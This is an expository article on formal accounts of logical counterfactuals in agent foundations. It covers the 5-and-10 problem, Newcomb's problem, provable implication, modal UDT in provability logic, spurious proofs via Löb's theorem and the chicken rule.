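# Competing Formal Accounts of Logical Counterfactuals and What Could Decide Between Them

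## The problem: what would happen if a fixed program returned something else

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a fixed computation had an output other than its actual one, such as "If this program had returned 5 instead of 10, its owner would have less money." It resembles an everyday counterfactual such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Striking the match was possible, but a deterministic program's output follows from its code by arithmetic, so supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and some of them are quite intuitive. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People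 can work out how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and their reasoning would seem just as good after a proof that P ≠ NP.

The topic belongs to agent foundations, a field between decision theory and mathematical logic that studies agents which are part of the world they reason about. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the discussion forum LessWrong. Logical counterfactuals matter in this field because a deterministic agent will take exactly one action but has to compare it with others to choose it.

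### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out with two short programs. The agent program A() returns 5 or 10, the number of dollars it takes. The universe program U() returns the resulting utility:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

Each program can refer to its own source code and to the other's, using a technique called quining. The problem involves no chance, hidden information or opponent, and A() should obviously return 10.

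Suppose A() returns 10. Then "A() = 10" is a true statement of arithmetic, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and "A() = 5" is a false one. But if A() returned 10 because of what doing so would lead to, some part of its code must have computed what returning 5 would lead to and compared the two results.

The simplest "if" in logic cannot do this job alone. The material conditional P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since "A() = 5" is false, all of these are true:

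- A() = 5 → U() = 5
- A() = 5 → U() = 0
- A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000

An agent that relied on the first line would take the 10, and one that relied on the third would take the 5. Truth does not distinguish the two lines, and neither does provability, because a formal system that proves A() ≠ 5 also proves every conditional that starts with A() = 5. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Slepnev (2011) remarks that in a deterministic universe it is true that a different choice "would have caused Santa to appear". Slepnev calls such conditionals "silly", as opposed to "serious", and admits that nobody can say exactly what the difference is. The problem can also affect what an agent does. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple proof-searching version of A() that takes the 5 whenever it has enough time to search.

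Conditional probability and the usual philosophical semantics for counterfactuals are more sophisticated tools, but they fail in the same case. The conditional probability of U() = 5 given A() = 5 is the probability of both divided by the probability of A() = 5, which is 0/0 for an agent that knows its output is not 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents the usual semantics, which counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds, or if there are no such worlds. On that account, all three lines above are true again. Some philosophers reject this treatment of impossible antecedents.

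If an agent has a little doubt about its own output, as any real agent arguably does, the fraction is well defined, but its value can be absurd. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on the better action, the agent is damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the better action may get the lower score.

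Someone looking at U() from outside could simply delete A() from its code and write 5 in its place. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The code of a universe need not mark which part is the agent. It might also contain a second program B(), written in another language, that always returns the same value as A(). Replacing A() but not B() would then describe a situation in which two equivalent programs disagree.

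### Where the question came from

Programs like B() are the reason the question arose at all. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both. Slepnev writes the case, with a perfect predictor, as a program in which A() = 1 means taking one box:

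```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box2 if A() = 1, otherwise box1 + box2
```

The program calls A() twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. What the agent should do seems to depend on whether "if A() returned something else" applies to both calls or only to the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the disagreement into one formula. If one leaves out observations, every theory in contention tells the agent to maximise

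EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ) · V(oⱼ),

where the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, V(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and P(a ↪ oⱼ) is the probability that oⱼ comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The theories differ over the hooked arrow.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the arrow is ordinary conditional probability, so an act's value depends on what one would expect after learning that the agent does it. EDT recommends taking one box because learning that the agent does so would be good news about what the opaque box contains.

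Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. It recommends taking both boxes, since the predictor has already made its prediction and the transparent box adds 1,000 dollars either way.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) rates the possible outputs of its algorithm, and lets everything that depends logically on the algorithm, including the prediction in Newcomb's problem, vary with the output. It takes one box in that problem. It also chooses a policy, a rule from observations to actions, before taking any observation into account.

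A prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs illustrates the contrast. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other program's cooperating, calculates that cooperation is worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, and defects. UDT compares the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperates. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, the CDT calculation includes cases where one program cooperates and its duplicate defects, which is logically impossible. So CDT also relies on an impossible supposition, though a different one from UDT's.

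UDT goes back to a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, with access to its own source code and an input X, and to consider what follows if S returns Y on that input instead of Z. Some consequences are computational: every program that calls S as a subroutine will receive Y. Others are logical. A program that never calls S may call some S′ that always agrees with S, or that always returns the first bit of S's output, and its run will change too. For less clear cases, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to the ways the relevant programs might run, given each possible output of S. Dai left open how that subroutine should work, and the formal accounts of logical counterfactuals can be read as proposals for how to fill in this part of the theory. Eight years later,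 Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory is closely related to UDT, named the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning as their theory's main drawback relative to CDT.

They also rule out one way around the problem, which is for an agent to ask what would happen if it ran a different program. That supposition is consistent, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the program the agent really runs. To keep the prediction in step with the action, the agent must suppose that the predictor's model of the old program behaved like the new one. This amounts to supposing that the old program had a different output, which raises the original question again.

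### The logic the accounts rely on

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction. Since numbers can code programs and their runs, "A() = 10" can be written as a sentence of PA. If an ordinary program halts, PA proves the correct statement of its output, with a proof that follows the run step by step. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the actual natural numbers. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the theory never prove a contradiction.

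We write □φ for "φ is provable in PA". This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, because it amounts to the claim that some number codes a PA proof of φ. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ is the sentence "PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom therefore gives a theory that is consistent but not sound.

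Anyone who trusts PA will accept □φ → φ for every sentence φ, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the theorem answered a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by the theorem it proves H, and H is true. Taking φ to be ⊥ recovers Gödel's theorem, since □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥.

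The proof assumes that PA proves □φ → φ. A general result about self-reference, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The next step can be carried out inside PA. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, and so is □ψ, because one can check a proof. It follows that φ is provable, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. By the assumption, PA then proves □ψ → φ, which it also proves equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. Hence it also proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

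MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces an exposition by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that Löb's theorem (1955) comes up so often in this field because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. If an agent's code has it make φ true whenever it finds a proof of φ, then □φ → φ may be provable from the code alone. In that case, φ is also provable by Löb's theorem, whether or not the agent's programmer wanted it to be.

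Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) separates this behaviour of □ from the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas contain only sentence letters, the usual connectives and □. It extends ordinary propositional logic with two axioms, □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □(□A → A) → □A, and a rule for inferring □A from any theorem A. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. For instance, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, and correspondingly there are sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can check whether any given formula is a theorem.

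GL is useful for agents because of its fixed-point theorem. For any formula F(p) in which the letter p occurs only inside boxes, there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ F(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, the equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) applies the theorem to a small agent that carries over directly to the 5-and-10 problem. Let A() return 10 if PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and otherwise 5. Let a stand for "A() = 10" and u for "U() = 10". The agent's code gives a ↔ □(a → u), and the universe's code gives u ↔ a. Substitution yields a ↔ □(a → a). The formula inside the box is a tautology and hence provable, so a is true. This calculation gives the only solution to the seemingly circular definition, and the agent takes the 10.

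That agent needs to find out whether a proof exists, however long it may be. The accounts often give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program ever stops. A program that searches through all PA proofs for one of φ stops exactly when □φ is true, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether φ is provable. The oracle also has an important second effect, which is that PA need not be able to prove what a program with an oracle returns. Let C() return 10 if there is no PA proof of 0 = 1, and 5 if there is one. Since PA is consistent, C() returns 10, but PA cannot prove this because it would then have proved its own consistency.

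A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms hold. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence that PA does not prove is false in at least one model. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, □⊥ is true in some models. These models are nonstandard, meaning that they contain extra elements larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element does not correspond to any proof that anyone could write down, and 0 = 1 is still false in the model.

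C() = 5 is true in these models. If C() is the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves C() = 5 → U() = 5 from the code of U(). It does not prove C() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000, because the two conditionals together would refute C() = 5 and so establish the consistency of PA. So for this agent, provable conditionals distinguish between outcomes even though the antecedent is false. It is less clear that a model containing a "proof" of 0 = 1 is a good guide to what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

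### Three accounts, and two views of what divides them

Modal UDT, a decision procedure written in GL, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably implies one. The chicken rule tells an agent to immediately take any action it can prove it will not take, so a sound theory can never prove that the agent will not take a particular action. The inductor conditional replaces proof with expected utility given an action, computed from the prices of a logical inductor. A logical inductor is a computable process that prices sentences like a market and that no efficient trader can exploit without limit.

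These accounts can give different answers about the same A() and U(), and there are two ways to understand the disagreement. On one view, there is a correct notion of what would happen if A() returned something else, the accounts are attempts to capture it, and a good enough argument or theorem could show which of them succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards this view when they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Their evidence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" before anyone knows whether the claim is a contradiction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hard case is an agent that can already prove the supposition false. The P = NP example is more relevant, because the reasoning there still seems to make sense after the supposition is refuted.

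On the other view, the parties mean different things by "would have". Ordinary counterfactuals already allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats W. V. Quine's example that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or he would have used catapults. Either can be right, depending on what the speaker holds fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar case, in which an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learns that she took the $1 bill should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Someone who asks what would have happened if she had taken it should answer that she would simply have been poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares think only the second question is the right one for a chooser, whereas a defender of EDT would say the first is.

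Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether questions about the effects of a contradictory output are even meaningful. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the idea that agents invent their counterfactuals and that none are correct, but they do not think this removes the puzzle, because nobody has formally described what intelligent agents do when they make decisions. If no counterfactuals are correct, a theorem can still establish that agents using one notion earn more money or learn faster than agents using another. Researchers could accept every such theorem and still disagree about what A() would have got if it had returned 5.

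## Counterfactuals as provable implications

The earliest of the three accounts treats a counterfactual as a material conditional that can be proved. Action a leads to utility u if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it also proves this conditional for every u, so the action counts as leading to every utility. How well the account works therefore depends on the agent that uses it, and most of the research has gone into writing agents for which PA cannot prove that an action won't be taken, or which never act on such a proof.

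### Slepnev's proof-searching agent

Slepnev described an agent of this kind in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent, A(), searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "A() = a → U() = u", then returns the a from the theorem with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, where A() = 1 means taking one box and A() = 2 means taking both, PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" from the code of U() alone, so the agent takes one box.

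This agent does not need to be told where it is in the universe. If U() also contains the twin program B(), and there is a short enough proof that A() and B() always agree, then the consequences of "A() = 5" include "B() = 5", so the problem of replacing only one of them does not arise.

The agent also avoids acting on silly conditionals, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem it found a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and took the 5. It would also have found the ordinary theorem "A() = 10 → U() = 10". Together the two refute "A() = 10", and a few lines later they yield "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000". The agent would have found that theorem too and taken the 10, just after PA had proved that it would not. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent never finds the silly theorem. The argument requires a proof-length limit large enough for the ordinary proof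 and the few extra lines.

A reader's comment under the post points out that this argument covers only the conditional on which the agent acts, which must come true because the agent makes its antecedent true. If the agent takes the 10 after also proving "A() = 5 → U() = 5", the argument does not show that it would have got 5 by taking the 5. The commenter says this claim has "no clear meaning" beyond the fact that the search found the theorem. On this view, provable implication helps an agent choose well but does not explain what "would have" means.

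The length limit is also arbitrary. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev complains that it is a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the universe program. The natural alternative is to drop the limit and let the agent stop as soon as it has one theorem for each action, but that agent can fail on the 5-and-10 problem.

### How a valid proof can mislead an agent

Slepnev describes the danger in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). Suppose the agent's first theorem about taking the 10 is "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The agent compares 0 with 5, takes the 5 and stops. PA can then prove that "A() = 10" is false by following the agent's run, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" really is a theorem. Theorems that hold only because the agent provably does not take the action are called spurious counterfactuals. The agent in Slepnev's earlier post avoids this problem because it keeps searching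 until it finds the ordinary theorem, which conflicts with the spurious one.

So far this shows only that the bad outcome would be self-consistent. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how it can happen. In the following derivation, "PA ⊢ φ" means that PA proves φ, and the agent "assigns" to each action the utility in the first theorem it finds about that action.

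1. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the code of U().
2. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5 → U() = 5). PA can check the proof in line 1.
3. (∗) PA ⊢ the agent assigns 5 to taking the 5.
4. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10). The agent returns only one value.
5. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0). A refuted antecedent implies anything.
6. (∗) PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → the agent assigns 0 to taking the 10.
7. PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → A() = 5. By lines 3 and 6, the agent compares 5 with 0.
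8. PA ⊢ A() = 5. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 7.

Since PA is sound, the agent takes the 5.

The two starred lines do not follow from the lines before them. Each infers from the existence of a proof that the agent finds that proof first, which PA can justify only if it also proves facts about the order of the agent's search. For line 6, PA must prove that if there is a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0", the agent reaches it before any proof that assigns a different utility to taking the 10. The starred steps cannot be provable for every agent and every pair of numbers, because the same reasoning with the actions exchanged would then prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

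However, they are available for some ordinary agents. One example is an agent with a halting oracle that goes down a list of possible utilities for each action and checks whether PA proves that the action implies each one. Suppose its list for the 5 begins with 5 and its list for the 10 begins with 0. With the oracle, the agent finds a proof exactly when one exists, so both starred lines hold and the agent takes the 5.

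Benson-Tilsen shows that for an agent of this type only two numbers matter for each action: the true utility and the first utility on the list. If PA proves that an action yields two different utilities, it proves that the agent doesn't take that action, and therefore that the action yields every utility on the list, including the first. Otherwise it proves only the true utility. In a simple universe like U(), one can therefore calculate the agent's action from these pairs.

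An agent that knows nothing about its own search order can still go wrong if it relies on another program's proof search. Slepnev describes such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem. A separate program, Q(), supplies the agent with proofs. The agent checks the proof it receives and takes action a if the proof is valid and shows that a yields u while any other action yields at most u. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it does not take the 5 it gets at most 5", and let Q() search for a proof of X and give it to the agent.

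If X is provable, Q() finds a proof, and the agent accepts it and takes the 5. The first half of X is then true by the code of U(), and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that 5 is the best it can do and takes the 5.

Such a supplier can arise without being designed. Suppose the branch of U() that returns 10 first runs a long and complicated computation. The ordinary proof that the 10 is better has to follow that computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay short. A search that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returns 0 instead, the same search may lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason. So an agent can check every proof and still choose badly, and the remedy has to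 change which questions it asks and in what order.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT, which Slepnev proposed as a reformulation of his halting-oracle agent, fixes the order. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) introduced the idea of writing agents as formulas of GL in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used it to build programs that read each other's source code, can cooperate without being exact copies, and never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

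Number the possible outcomes from 1 (best) to n (worst) and the actions from 1 to m. Let Aᵢ stand for "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ for "outcome j occurs". The agent's program is a double loop:

```
for each outcome j = 1, ..., n:
    for each action i = 1, ..., m:
        if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ: return i
return 1
```

The agent first looks for an action that provably implies the best outcome, then for one that provably implies the second best, and so on. It takes the first such action it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action, here action 1.

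To turn the program into GL, one writes down when it returns i. For every action other than the default, the formula is

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) ],

where the large ∧ runs over all pairs (l, k) that the loop reaches before (j, i), meaning that l < j, or l = j and k < i. In words, for some outcome j, PA proves that action i implies j, and PA proves none of the implications about which the agent asked earlier. For action 1 one adds a further alternative, that PA proves none of the implications at all. The formulas guarantee that the agent takes exactly one action, since either there is a first provable pair or there is none.

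The universe has its own formulas, which define each Uⱼ in terms of the Aᵢ. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains, the universe can run the agent, so the letters Aᵢ may occur outside boxes in its formulas. The agent cannot run the universe that contains it and has to reason about it instead, so every letter in the agent's formulas is inside a box. The fixed-point theorem needs this condition, and it then gives a unique solution for the agent and the universe together. Because GL is decidable, an ordinary computer can find out what modal UDT does in such a universe, even though the agent uses an oracle. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023), in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, describe a prototype theorem prover for GL inside HOL Light, a program for checking formal proofs.

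In the 5-and-10 problem, the outcomes are getting 10 and getting 5. If the agent considers the 10 before the 5, it first checks whether PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10". PA proves this, so the agent takes the 10.

The other order is more instructive. Let t stand for "A() = 10", so that "A() = 5" is ¬t and "U() = 10" is equivalent to t. The first question is now whether PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10", which is ¬t → t, or simply t. If so, the agent takes the 5. If not, it asks whether PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", gets the answer yes and takes the 10. The agent therefore takes the 10 exactly if PA does not prove that it will:

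t ↔ ¬□t.

The solution to this equation is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes the 10, but PA cannot prove that the agent does.

Benson-Tilsen's derivation fails at line 6. Even if PA proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", the agent would have checked for a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" first. Soares and Fallenstein give the general argument. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves that a implies the best outcome, so the agent must stop during its first pass through the actions. It cannot stop at a, because then PA would have proved something false. It must stop at another action that provably implies the best outcome, and because PA is sound, it gets that outcome.

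Modal UDT can thus have spurious counterfactuals only when it gets the best possible outcome anyway. In the 5-and-10 problem with the 10 considered first, for example, PA proves that the agent takes the 10. It therefore also proves spurious implications about taking the 5, but these don't affect the choice. The best-first order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule in other versions of UDT. In Benson-Tilsen's setting, only a best-first order guarantees the best result in every simple universe.

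Trying payoffs from highest to lowest also gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Neither action provably leads to the best payoff, 3, so Soares and Fallenstein's agent moves on to 2, finds that cooperating provably leads to it, and cooperates.

### Models of PA as possible worlds

PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models, so an equivalent definition is that a leads to u if U() = u in every model of PA in which A() = a. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein suggests thinking of these models as the "impossible possible worlds" that the agent uses to compare its actions.

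This resembles the philosophers' closest-worlds semantics, but without a measure of closeness. All models with A() = a count equally, however strange, and if even one has a different utility, the question has no answer.

The various models can be described using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, including □⊥, and this level describes the models in which PA is inconsistent. Level 1 describes those in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and higher levels continue the pattern. GL proves a formula without sentence letters if the formula is true at every level. Such a formula is true of the actual natural numbers if it is true at all sufficiently high levels.

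Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem considers the 5 first. At level 0 everything is provable, so the agent gets a yes to its first question and takes the 5. At level 1, "A() = 5 → U() = 10" is no longer provable, because it is false at level 0, and the agent takes the 10, as it does at all higher levels. This agent is therefore equivalent to the earlier program C(), which returns 5 only in models where PA is inconsistent, and PA proves the right payoff for each action.

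The answer is right because U() depends only on the action. The models in which the agent takes the 5 differ from the real world in their arithmetic as well as in the action, but here the difference in arithmetic happens not to affect the value of U().

### Judging another agent's choice

An agent uses first-person counterfactuals while it is choosing, and an observer needs third-person counterfactuals to judge what another agent should have done. Soares and Fallenstein show that running modal UDT's double loop on another agent's program can give badly wrong third-person counterfactuals. Suppose an agent always returns Low, and the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. If the loop tries Med before High, it first checks whether PA proves that returning Med implies a value of 3. PA proves this implication because it proves that the agent does not return Med, so the loop returns Med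 as the best action. Modal UDT is protected against such errors only when it evaluates its own actions, because the argument for its safety relies on the agent acting on what the search finds.

Fallenstein's definition adds a condition that catches the error. The agent and the universe are now fixed formulas without free letters, and action i leads to outcome j if

- GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and
- GL does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

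If there is exactly one such j, the definition gives an answer. It can fail in two ways. If GL proves ¬Aᵢ, there are "not enough counterfactuals", because the agent does not take action i in any model of PA. If GL proves neither ¬Aᵢ nor any implication from Aᵢ to an outcome, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because different models in which the agent takes action i have different outcomes.

For an agent that always takes its third action, A₁ and A₂ are ⊥ and A₃ is ⊤. GL refutes the first two, and the definition returns no answer about either. Fallenstein thinks this is reasonable. If an outcome in the universe has the formula ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤), nothing in the formula shows which symbols are calls to the agent and which are part of the surroundings. A better definition might use the richer structure of a real universe, but this one at least indicates that it has no answer, whereas the double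 loop gave a wrong one.

Fallenstein calls an agent and a universe "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. When modal UDT and its universe meet this condition, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best available outcome, a result Fallenstein calls "rather trivial". The condition is stricter than necessary. When modal UDT considers the 10 first in the 5-and-10 problem, GL proves that it does not take the 5, so the pair is not fully informative, even though the agent does as well as possible. Fallenstein therefore also accepts cases in which some action provably implies the best outcome.

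Full information does not guarantee correct answers, though. Fallenstein warns that in some universes the definition yields an answer to every question and modal UDT still does something that looks wrong.

### When utility depends on what PA can prove

The trouble begins when U() itself depends on facts that differ between models of PA. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a small example:

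```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent:    return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent:  return 0
    if A() = 2:                         return 5
```

The agent returns 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and 2 otherwise. It takes action 2, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", although one would expect action 1 to yield 10 because PA is consistent.

To see why, suppose that A() = 1. Then the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA can also verify a successful search, so it proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10. But U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and U() returns 0. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

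PA does not refute A() = 1, because in a model where PA is inconsistent the search succeeds trivially. Both of Fallenstein's conditions therefore hold, and the definition implies that action 1 leads to 0. The post attributes the error to a step that reasons backwards, from the action to the success of the search that caused it. Working out what an action would bring about normally involves cutting the links between the action and its causes and following only its effects, but provable implication has no equivalent of this cut.

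Modal UDT behaves the same way here if it considers action 1 before action 2. If it considers action 2 first, the agent takes action 2 at level 0, so it takes action 1 only in models where PA is consistent. PA then proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The universe and what each action yields are the same in both cases. The arbitrary choice of order changed which action the agent takes in models where PA is inconsistent. It is hard to accept that this order could affect what action 1 would have yielded.

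The example was aimed at a different proposal, an informal conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. Roughly, if PA has a short proof that φ implies ψ and only much longer proofs that φ implies ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really have happened if φ. This would have distinguished serious conditionals from silly ones. But if the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the less plausible conditional has the shorter proof. PA still proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", and the length of that proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", by running the agent and finding that it returns 2, but any such proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

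In other universes the agent finds no provable implications at all. Let U() return 0 if PA proves its own inconsistency, and otherwise pay 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. PA is sound and so proves no such thing, which means that action 2 is better. Modal UDT considers action 1 first and also has it as its default. The levels give the following results:

| Level | First provable implication | Action | Utility |
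|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 implies 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 2 implies 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | action 1 implies 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | action 2 implies 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 and above | none | 1 (default) | 5 |

By level 4, each action has occurred with two different utilities, so PA proves nothing about the utility of either one. In Fallenstein's terms, both actions have ambiguous counterfactuals. The agent takes its default action and gets 5. If the default had been action 2, it would have got 10, but only by luck.

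Adding an axiom that PA does not prove its own inconsistency would solve this case, and some optimality theorems rely on such additions. Within PA, the problem also arises in universes whose definitions do not refer to consistency explicitly. Soares and Fallenstein expect it wherever other agents search for proofs about what this agent will do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. PA cannot prove that the box is empty, because it would then prove that some statement is unprovable in PA, and hence that PA is consistent. If the first action modal UDT considers is taking one box, it finds no provable implication and falls back on its default action.

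## The chicken rule: taking any action one can prove one will not take

Modal UDT avoids harmful spurious counterfactuals through the order of its search. The chicken rule, due to Vladimir Nesov, is an older remedy. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes it the first step of an agent with three steps:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
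3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Nesov's own wording, in a comment under the post, was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

### Why the rule never fires

Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action. The agent checks its actions in a fixed order and takes the first one for which it finds such a proof. PA would then have proved a false statement, which is impossible because PA is sound. The chicken rule therefore never determines what the agent does, but because it is in the agent's code, there is no action that PA can prove the agent won't take.

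It follows that PA proves at most one utility for each action. If it proved both "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would also prove "A() ≠ 10". In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U(), so the agent can't find a proof of any other utility for either action, and it takes the 10.

Slepnev first wrote that the theory would be inconsistent if the rule fired, then changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader objected. Commenters under the post explained the difference. Let a be the first action the agent checks. If PA proves "A() ≠ a", it also proves that such a proof exists, and from the agent's code it then derives "A() = a", which is a contradiction. The consistency of PA is therefore enough to ensure that the rule does not fire on a. For the second action, b, PA can derive "A() = b" only under the assumption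 that the rule did not fire on a, which follows in PA from the assumption that PA is consistent. A proof of "A() ≠ b" would therefore lead PA to prove its own inconsistency, which would be false but not a contradiction.

The agent needs a halting oracle because it must know that no proof exists before it moves on to step 2. An ordinary program can run a bounded version. For each action, it searches PA's proofs in order of length, takes the action if it finds a proof that it won't take it, and moves on to the next action once it has found a utility. If PA is consistent, the agent never finds a proof of "A() ≠ a" before it finds a utility for a. If it did, it would stop and return a, and because that run is finite, PA could also prove "A() = a". Spurious theorems whose proofs go through "A() ≠ a" therefore come too late to affect the agent's choice.

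Löb's theorem also has a bounded form, so self-referential arguments do not require unlimited proof searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version to show that two copies of a program that searches for a proof, at most k long, of the other's cooperation both cooperate once k is large enough.

One objection is that a contradiction can arise without any proof about the action itself. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. One proves from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. One also proves that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Supposing that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove that choosing 10 yields any utility one likes.

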